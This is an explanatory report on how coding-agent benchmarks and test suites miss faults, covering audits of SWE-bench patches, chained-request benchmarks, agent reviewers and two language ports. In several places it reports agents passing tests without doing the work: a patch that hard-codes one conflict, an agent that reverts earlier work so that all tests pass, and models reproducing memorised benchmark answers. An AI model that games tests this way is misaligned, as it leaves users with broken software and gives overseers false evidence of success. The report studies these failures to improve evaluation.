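SWE-bench counts a patch as correct only if it passes all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If adding the currency column were a SWE-bench task, the fail-to-pass test might check that each exported invoice has a currency, and the test that finds the total by column name would be a pass-to-pass test. The billing agent's patch would pass both, even though it moves the total to column G.

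The second group is weaker than it sounds. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still pass.

Most of the later audits use the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). To select them, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

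### Checking the patches that passed

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 patches that had passed every test, all from one agent running on GPT-4, and compared each with the developers' version. They concluded that 78 of the patches (31%) had passed only because the tests were weak. Of these, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed a different file or function from the one the developers had changed.

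Another 82 patches (33%) solved tasks in which the report or its comments already gave the solution. Excluding both groups reduced the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. That drop is better evidence about the agent's skill than about the risk of shipping its work, because a patch copied from a comment can still be correct.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The researchers marked one patch as wrong because it reversed only the keys of a dictionary (a Python container that stores values under keys), while the developers' patch reversed the whole dictionary. In current versions of Python, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches should behave alike.

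Reading patches by hand is slow, so for *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests. They ran these on the developers' patch and on patches from dozens of agents, and two researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. One task was to make the charting library seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test had values missing from both x and y. When a new test had values missing only from x, one agent's patch stopped with an error.

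The new tests exposed gaps in 36 tasks. The researchers also found that the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs got test names wrong when a result ran over several lines. After correcting both problems, they counted 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passing. Of these, 169 were in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks.

The scores moved only a little because the patches came from so many agents. The leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up's fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied. A one-point difference between two agents therefore means very little. There are probably more wrong patches than the method found, because it detects a mistake only if one of the new tests triggers it.

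Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench's tests. When they ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One patch for Django, a framework for building websites, saved session data in an old format, but Django's own code for that format could not read the data. Django already had a test that caught this, but SWE-bench had not run it.

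The researchers then used their own tool, PatchDiff, in which a language model looks for a test that passes with either the developers' patch or the agent's, but not both. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51 because nobody had specified the behaviour in question.

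Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but caused a regression elsewhere. One was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When a certain setting was off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy then accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. This is a milder form of what GenProg did when it deleted features to make a test pass.

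Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong. Since 7.8% failed tests the projects already had, running the full suite would have caught about 70% of the wrong ones. A company that runs only some of its tests on each change to save time should at least run the rest before release.

The undecided patches are harder to deal with. If the 77 are typical, about a fifth of all passing patches behaved differently from the developers' version, and nobody could tell from the repository alone whether the difference was right or wrong. The moved column would fall into this group, because an auditor who didn't know about the bookkeeper would have no reason to object to it.

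### Stronger agents and larger tasks

The agents in those audits are now old, and their tasks were mostly small bug fixes. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits work by newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on five benchmarks. An auditing agent splits the written request into requirements, looks for any that the patch may have missed, and writes a test for each one. The test counts only if it passes on the benchmark's reference solution and fails on the patch. A second agent then compares the test with the request and rejects it if it checks something that wasn't requested.

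The system found a violated requirement in 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Passing attempts | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 fixes to Python projects | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 larger changes in several languages | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 113 new tasks written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SkillsBench | 13 coding tasks from contributors | 55 | 18.2% |
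| SWE-Marathon | 2 long tasks written by experts | 28 | 53.6% |
| All five | 1,359 | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the wrong attempts, so the differences between benchmarks are more informative. The rate may be so much higher on the larger tasks because they contain more requirements for an agent to overlook and for the benchmark's tests to leave out. DeepSWE's tests were written by hand specifically to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench, so careful test writing evidently didn't solve the problem.

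One of the wrong attempts, from SWE-bench Pro, involved Navidrome, a program for streaming one's own music collection. The task was to record every image file belonging to an album. The request explicitly required a new database column for this, followed by a rescan of the music. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch collected the image names and added a matching field to the program, but did not create the column.

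The benchmark ran only one test, which checked that a folder scan found `cover.jpg`, and its list of pass-to-pass tests was empty. That test executed only 6.7% of the lines the patch added. Running Navidrome's older tests for saving and loading data would have exposed the problem immediately, because they fail on this patch with the message "no such column".

In another attempt, the agent was asked to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, report how many of a user's notes it could not move because of a conflict. The agent's patch always reported one, and it passed because the benchmark's test had exactly one conflict. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the agent meant to cheat, since part of the request could be read as describing a single failure.

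Language models made all of these judgements, and some requests were so unclear that the verdict was a matter of opinion. In one DeepSWE task, all 30 attempts that the researchers examined failed a new test of a setting's starting value because the request allowed two readings and the reference solution followed the other one. When a request doesn't state a requirement and most models miss it, the researchers blame the request and don't count the failure against the patch.

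This rule is fair to the agents, but it limits what the audit can show about users. The request for a currency column mentioned neither column F nor the bookkeeper. The second agent would probably reject a test for the column's position, and the audit would then count the billing agent's patch as correct. The figures in the table mostly measure how often agents left out part of a request, and are a weaker measure of how often they broke something that nobody mentioned.

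### Whether maintainers would accept the change

Human reviewers can also judge whether a passing patch is acceptable. In a small comparison of test results with human review, published in August 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests on 38% of them. The researchers read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and thought none could be merged without further work.

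Only one of those four had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The researchers estimated that passing pull requests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, for tasks that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. Four cases, judged by reviewers who did not maintain the projects, are only weak evidence of how large the difference might be.

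A larger study followed in March 2026, this time with real maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 pull requests from agents. The agents' models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers said whether they would merge each pull request or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it.

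Maintainers disagree with one another, and they can be stricter on one day than on the next. To measure this, the researchers slipped in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The researchers counted any patch that failed SWE-bench's tests as rejected.

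After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

Not all of those rejections indicate problems for users. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and two of the three reasons concern behaviour: the patch didn't resolve the reported issue, or it broke other code. The third was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Users never see this, although it may make later changes riskier.

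The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed at their main function. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only problem was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. The 24 points therefore overstate the share of passing changes that would break a product for its users.

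The researchers list other reasons for caution. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a pull request after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised the solutions because the problems were old. The study covers only a quarter of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and its newest model dates from late 2025. The researchers found signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models they included.

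### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also be too strict and fail a patch that does everything the request asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark).

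In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description never mentioned. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests loaded `get_annotation`, a function the developers had created for their own fix. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before the tests checked any diagrams.

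In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work the description didn't mention. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three separate problems with one function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only the third.

These figures are compatible with the maintainers' study, even though it found a valid patch among the failures for only 1 of 27 problems, because the two samples were very different. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are bound to be more common, while the 27 problems came from a pilot and a later check. Both results would fit a benchmark in which most tests are fair but the hardest remaining tasks often have unfair ones.

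### Where the benchmarks stand now

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. One model solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, apparently helped by such knowledge. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

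OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Investigating agents flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

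People disagree about which kind of error is more common in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and its agents did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks that found lenient tests to be among the most common faults. Yao and colleagues found in their audit that 29.2% of passing attempts were wrong, which also suggests that weak tests are widespread. OpenAI's reviewers looked closely at only 286 tasks picked out by an automatic filter, so they may have missed tasks that seemed to work well because every attempt passed.

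In one task from the LessWrong audit, an agent fails the tests if it implements a rule correctly and passes if it repeats an old bug. The task uses Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, which once had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark copied Flipt's tests from that period.

Newer benchmarks are designed to grade more of what a maintainer would care about. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for 87 projects. Its graders give partial credit but treat some faults as blockers, because a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that had them. For nearly half of the tasks, the engineers also supplied alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive patches, and the grader must classify each one correctly before the task is used.

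Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on this benchmark and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. Pigott chose the tasks because they are difficult for current models, so the models probably do better on everyday work.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every published ranking to come with a record of its audits. The record would list the unstated requirements that the tests assume, report any checks for leaked answers, and give a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. A company choosing an agent could ask for such a record, but it would learn only how the agent did on other people's software.

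### Reading a passing result

A reviewer of the currency column should first find out which tests ran and what they compared. The Navidrome patch, for example, had to pass only one test. Running the new tests on the old code also helps, because a test that already passed there is no evidence that the requested feature works. A coverage report limited to the changed lines shows which parts of the patch no test has executed. For the billing program, the reviewer would see that every line of the new export code ran and that the only assertion about the total looked it up by column name.

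The reviewer should next establish who wrote the tests. If the agent wrote them for this change, they may be based on the same misunderstanding of the request as the code, as with the late fee. Tests written before the task, or from a customer's own example, are better evidence. The reviewer should also look for edits to existing tests.

The reviewer can then compare the patch with the request and look for anything extra. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues examined by hand, 21 differed from the developers' version because the agent had changed additional behaviour, and only 4 because it had left something out. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. Moving existing columns is an addition of this kind. Nobody asked for it, and the agent could have met the request without it, so the reviewer can send the patch back without knowing about the bookkeeper.

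How much more checking a change needs after its tests pass depends on the harm an undetected fault could do. Brooker, who works at Amazon Web Services, argues in *It's time to be right* that the frequency and seriousness of defects will limit the use of agents more than their abilities will. People accept frequent mistakes in a summary of an email about a football league. If defects are rare but serious, the work still needs experts who understand the system well enough to review and debug it. A misplaced button and a lost payment count equally in a pass rate, so Brooker wants benchmarks to record how serious each failure is.

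Invented figures for the billing company illustrate the difference. Suppose 5% of changes that pass the tests contain a fault the tests missed, and an hour of someone's time costs $60. A fault in the colour of the invoice header might cost $50 to fix, so the expected loss is $2.50 and an hour of checking would be a waste. A wrong total in the accounts of 40 customers, at $500 each, would cost $20,000, so the expected loss is $1,000. Even if better tests cut the 5% to 0.5%, the expected loss would still be $100, and it would be worth spending an hour opening the new export in a customer's workbook if that would reliably expose the fault.

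## Judging a series of changes: how unnoticed breakage accumulates

A mistake that nobody notices can also cause errors in later changes. Suppose the billing company never finds out that its agent counts late fees from the invoice date instead of the due date. The company then asks the agent for an email that warns customers a week before a fee. The agent reuses the existing code for the fee date, so customers get the warning 24 days after the invoice, when they still have six days to pay. The email code works correctly with the date it receives, but the company now has two features to repair.

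SWE-bench and similar benchmarks can't show this effect, because each task starts from code that people wrote and ends after one patch. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead give an agent a series of requests and make it build on its own earlier work.

### Twenty requests in a row

The largest of these benchmarks is BOBA-Bench, from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. For each request, a language model wrote a specification from the tests the original developers had added. The agent receives the specification but never sees those tests.

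The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. When it reports that it has finished, a separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, along with the project's original tests. The program records a silent miss if the new request's tests fail, as well as any regressions in the other tests. The agent isn't told about either, and it gets the next request regardless.

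Ten agents attempted every chain eight times. They all used the same simple software around the model, with models ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their results include three success rates that are easy to confuse:

- Agents completed about 95% of single requests when the code they started from had passed all its tests.
- Within chains, they completed 66% to 84% of requests, depending on the model.
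- They completed 51% of chains on average, meaning that the final program passed every hidden test.

The rate within chains is much lower than 95% mainly because a request counts as completed only if no earlier failure remains. The ten agents introduced a new failure in 8.6% of requests. In another 18.3%, they broke nothing new, but an earlier failure remained.

### How small failure rates compound

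Only 39% of the attempts got through a chain without a single miss or regression. If an agent fails at each request with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, its chance of getting through 20 requests without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. A failure rate of 4.6% gives

0.954<sup>20</sup> ≈ 39%.

The measured rate of first failures was mostly between 3% and 6%, depending on the model. It rose somewhat later in the chain, but assuming a constant rate predicted the share of chains each model finished without a failure to within three percentage points. The agents failed more chains than single requests mainly because each chain gave them 20 chances to fail.

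The same formula shows how reliable an agent must be for longer series.

| Chance of a failure at each request | No failure in 5 requests | No failure in 20 | No failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 79% | 39% | 1% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

More chains ended in a working state (51%) than stayed in one throughout (39%), because agents sometimes repaired an earlier fault while working on something else. About 27% of the tests that failed at some point later passed again, usually within one or two requests. But a company that releases each change as it is finished would have shipped the fault to customers before it was repaired.

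Some requests were much harder than others. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected if the positions had been independent. Giving the same work to a second agent therefore offers less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. On 19 of the chains, every attempt by every model failed.

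All these figures count only faults that a hidden test can detect. The hidden tests are a proxy for users' expectations. BOBA-Bench does not measure what users want, so it would miss the moved column, as SWE-bench would.

Untested breakage accumulates in the same way, though nobody has measured its rate. In the earlier invented example, a change had a 0.1% chance of breaking each of 40 untested behaviours, so it broke something about 4% of the time. After 20 such changes, the chance that at least one behaviour has broken is 1 − 0.999<sup>800</sup>, or about 55%, and every test may still pass.

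The projects in BOBA-Bench were also small, with a median of about 1,200 lines of code at the start of a chain. A larger program has more behaviour to break, but it may also have more tests.

### Why agents broke their own earlier work

Regressions were the most common cause of a chain's first failure for every model, accounting for 37% to 55% of first failures. These percentages depend on how a language model classified the cause of each failed attempt. Going by the test results alone, 44% of first failures included a test that had passed before. In the rest, only the new request's tests failed, and the language model attributed these failures to several causes, such as missed requirements and faulty logic.

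The judge also flagged many of the hidden tests as possibly unfair. A second model reran the doubtful cases and confirmed a problem with the tests in 17% of all failures, so the agents' true failure rate is probably somewhat lower than reported. However, for about 96% of the failed requests, another model or another attempt had passed when starting from correct code.

In 85% of the regressions that ended a clean run, the agent broke behaviour from an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back. Almost every request changed a file that an earlier one had also changed. The agent could run the project's original tests, but the hidden tests for its own recent work weren't in the project, and it no longer had the conversation in which it wrote that code.

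One such failure happened in Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function to give it extra behaviour. Two of them had to turn the function into a command even when used alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol built them correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to combine the decorators and didn't mention using one by itself.

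The agent searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It found that the two decorators had been "only just added in the latest commit", which was its own work on request 8, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It then changed them so that they no longer created a command on their own. All 41 visible tests for that part of the program passed, and so did the hidden test for request 9. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

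Keeping the tests from finished requests in the project helps prevent this. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the agents run the developers' tests for earlier requests, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. Some of that gain may have come from the tests revealing names and conventions that the next request also relied on.

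Outdated tests had the opposite effect in lkml, a library for a data-modelling language. Requests 2 and 3 removed the colon after a name in the program's output, but the project's visible tests still required it. While working on request 4, which didn't concern this output, Claude Fable 5 saw two of those tests fail. It confirmed that they had failed before its change, then put the colon back "so all tests pass". All 87 visible tests then passed, but the agent had undone part of its work on requests 2 and 3. It happened to repair the damage during request 7.

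### Building on a fault

An unnoticed fault also makes the next request more likely to fail. The table shows how often four of the models in BOBA-Bench succeeded at a request, grouped by the number of earlier requests still failing.

| Model | No earlier request failing | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |
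| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Part of this decline is because chains with failures contain harder requests. To control for this, the researchers had three models attempt the same requests starting from the original developers' code. After an unnoticed miss, GPT-6 Astra failed the next request 28.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% when it started from the developers' code. For Kimi K3, the figures were 25.0% and 5.6%. The difference was smaller for Claude Fable 5, at 21.8% and 13.1%, and could be due to chance.

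Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison throughout *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 series of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The task, the model and the hidden tests stay the same, so on average any difference comes from the inherited code.

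The researchers tested five coding systems with two models each, in 1,996 paired attempts. On average, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, building on their own work lowered the success rate by 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the other direction, so the losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

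The losses came almost entirely from inherited code that already failed earlier tests. Agents started from such code in 68% of attempts, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well building on their own earlier code as on the developers'. The measured difference was 2.7 points in favour of their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

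Some of these inherited failures were missing work rather than breakage, because in 28% of cases the agent had produced no usable change for the previous task. The models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were also fairly weak and usually solved no more than about half of the first tasks. A stronger agent would leave fewer failures, so its average loss would probably be smaller.

One case resembles the late fee. In unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, the first task was to accept such a list as text. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The next task needed similar code elsewhere. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own, it read the faulty code, copied the method and failed again.

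### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

Besides leaving faults behind, agents might write code that works but is hard to change. Pan and colleagues found no sign of this in code that passed the earlier tests. BOBA-Bench similarly reports that, on code that had passed every hidden test, agents were on average only 1 percentage point less successful when they had written the code themselves than when people had written it. The largest drop for any model was 3.6 points.

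Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, reached a different conclusion using their CodeThread method. They took 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions each task concerned. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the pass-to-pass tests and did not already solve the original task. An agent then attempted that task on the rewritten code and, separately, on the developers' code.

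Across 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), agents did worse on agent-written code than on developers' code in 12, by up to 13.1 points, and better in three. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those it was the developers' version. The models were older, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but that doesn't explain why BOBA-Bench and SWE-Maintain found so little difference.

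A more likely explanation is that "passing the tests" meant different things in different benchmarks. In BOBA-Bench and SWE-Maintain, each change had to pass hidden tests chosen or written to check that change. In CodeThread, the rewritten functions had to pass only the tests that the benchmark happened to include for existing behaviour, which could leave much of that behaviour unchecked.

The failures that Patel and colleagues examined fit this explanation. Agent-written code was more likely to cause trouble when the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors, whereas standard measures of complexity didn't predict trouble. For example, the developers' function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty one. With such a change, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high.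 These changes affect untested behaviour, so some of what looks like poor code may be unnoticed regressions. But a language model traced the later failure to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, and most of the failures remain unexplained.

The favourable results also come from work that had gone well. BOBA-Bench could compare the two kinds of code only where an agent had completed several requests in a row correctly. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects never reached that point. In SWE-Maintain, fewer than a third of the attempts started from code that passed all the earlier tests.

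SWE-Maintain includes a case where working code caused trouble later. The task was to make the scheduling library parse_crontab run on Python 3, which had dropped a name that the library used. The developers defined the missing name once for the whole file, while Claude Code replaced it only where the current task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later changes from the project's history added code that relied on the developers' definition, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version.

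*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task was to bring a program up to the state that its developers had reached an average of 233 days later. One agent read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, another changed the code, and they repeated this for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than 25% of the tasks without causing a regression at any point, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%. The agent that changed the code wasn't allowed to run any tests, so a normal coding agent would probably cause fewer regressions.

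When the agents succeeded, all 20 models tended to score below the developers on a maintainability index, a formula based partly on code complexity. Fifteen of them scored better than the developers on a style checker. The index's practical importance is doubtful, since Patel and colleagues found that complexity measures didn't predict which later tasks would fail.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom by letting them decide how to organise the code. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints, and at each one the agent must extend its own program to meet a new specification. The best of 15 agents passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no agent solved a whole problem. The agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as that of 473 human-written open-source Python projects, and scored 2.0 times as high on a measure of structural erosion. The human-written projects also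 deteriorated less often as they grew.

These results show that agents' code tends to become longer and more tangled, but not how much this contributes to later failures. An agent that fails its fifth checkpoint may have failed because of tangled code or because of a fault left over from the second. SWE-Maintain can separate these causes, but only over three tasks. Bad structure could well take longer than that to cause harm, as Zechner fears, and nobody has yet run the paired comparison over hundreds of changes.

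The evidence favours having a team look for faults before it tidies the code. A fault from one request already affects the next, while the harm from poor structure is less certain over a short series of changes.

### Asking another agent to review the work

A second agent might catch the faults before the next request. BOBA-Bench tested this by having each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewer could write and run its own tests, but didn't know which model had written the code.

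The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but judged both versions correctly in only 19% of the pairs.

These cases were difficult because every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it. A reviewer would probably do better on a random selection of mistakes, and some of the "wrong" implementations may have failed unfair tests. But a second agent is there to find the faults that the first one misses. Using the same model to write and review the code can cause more of these faults to be missed. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those from other models.

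### One message from outside

Agents did better when they were reliably told that something was wrong. In another run of the benchmark, an agent that failed any of the first 19 requests got a short message that verification had failed and that it should fix the program, with no description of the fault. It had one chance to do so, in a fresh conversation, before the next request arrived.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for seven of the ten models it was larger than chance would explain. The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression at some point by 3 to 9 points, perhaps because the agent had to work out its earlier code again before fixing it.

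A more specific message helped more. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its failed requests after one bare message and 28.8% after up to four. When the message named the failing tests, it repaired 44.5% in a single round, but it also broke a passing test in 12.0% of rounds, up from 7.2%. The billing company can be similarly specific without any hidden tests by telling the agent "The total in column F is now the tax" instead of "the export is wrong".

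The person reporting a problem doesn't have to be right every time. On 100 of the chains, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76% with accurate messages and 69% with none. When the researchers also rejected one in ten correct requests at random, it completed 71%, a difference from 76% that could be due to chance. When they rejected half of the correct requests, it completed 67%, so the messages no longer helped.

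In an earlier experiment in which the agent kept its conversation, requests failed no more often after a repaired fault than after correct work, but faults left in place did as much harm as before. The researchers therefore advise people to try out a feature before asking for anything that builds on it.

In the benchmark, the hidden tests run immediately, so the message always arrives before the next request. The billing company has no such tests for the bookkeeper's workbook, so it depends on the bookkeeper noticing a wrong sum at the end of the month. By then, the company's agent may have made dozens more changes to the export.

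## Before and during release: checks beyond the test suite

The bookkeeper notices a wrong sum only after the faulty export has caused harm. A company can look for such faults earlier by comparing the new version with the old one, using the new version as a customer would, and releasing it to a few customers first. The largest public example of agent-written code going through such checks is the translation of Bun into another programming language in 2026.

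### What Bun's tests held fixed

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and bundles code for websites. Its command-line program has more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to the language Rust in 11 days. Bun had long suffered from memory leaks and crashes, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work.)

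Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two reviewing agents examined each piece of code, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. The test suite was written in TypeScript and runs Bun from the outside, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the port in mid-May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and a manual check had confirmed that the tests were really running.

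Some readers suspected that the agents had passed the tests by changing them. Jarred Sumner replied in a forum comment that the port had deleted no test files and removed no assertions from existing tests. The port changed 28 test files, mostly by adding tests, and five new tests remained disabled because they covered known bugs in the port.

Some existing tests required an error when a settings file contained 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level and could read such files, so the tests now use 200,000 levels. Few users are likely to have depended on the old limit.

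By July, the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four.

| What broke | Cause | What a test would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Live updating of some React pages | A check also did necessary work, and Rust leaves such checks out of the version users get | The users' version of Bun, and a page in the middle of an edit |
| Reading some text files crashed Bun | The old code ignored a leftover byte, but the new code stopped | UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes |
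| Large projects crashed Bun | A placeholder value cut the limit on file names from 8.4 million to 270,272 | More file names than the new limit |
| The package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` | The new code handled colour markers after inserting the name instead of before | The exact text of the update screen |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For the text files, the team went back to ignoring the leftover byte. For the package names, it went back to having Bun process the colour markers before inserting the name.

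### Running the old and new versions side by side

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The old version supplies the expected results, so nobody has to write an assertion for each detail. A golden file holds expected results for a few saved inputs, while differential testing works for any input the team can run through both versions.

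*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes another port. Kling used Claude Code and Codex to move part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, an open-source web browser, from C++ to Rust. This part turns JavaScript into bytecode, the simpler instructions that the engine runs. From the start, Kling required the new code to produce the same bytecode as the old code, byte for byte.

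The port took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts, and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Neither of the two test suites, with 52,898 and 12,461 tests, showed a regression. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running at once, checking that they gave the same output for every piece of JavaScript on the pages. Ladybird (2026) reported within days that the Rust version was on by default on all platforms.

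Ladybird's zero regressions and Bun's 19 don't prove that the requirement made the difference. Bun's port was about 30 times as large, and Bun had far more users to find its faults. Ladybird's engine also turns one text into another, so its output is easy to compare, while much of Bun deals with networks, files and timing. Still, comparing the text of Bun's update screen in the two versions would have exposed the wrong package name. Finding the crash on large projects would have required a very large project as input.

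The drawback of this requirement was that the Rust code had to imitate the C++ code's internal patterns. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the team is comfortable retiring the old version. Requiring identical output also preserves any bugs in the old version.

GitHub's Scientist, a Ruby library, makes the same comparison on live requests. It runs both the old and the new code, gives the user the old result, and records any difference. This checks the new code on real data that nobody would have thought to put in a test, but it means doing the work twice. As with replayed requests, developers must keep the second run from charging real cards, so the method best suits code that only reads or calculates something.

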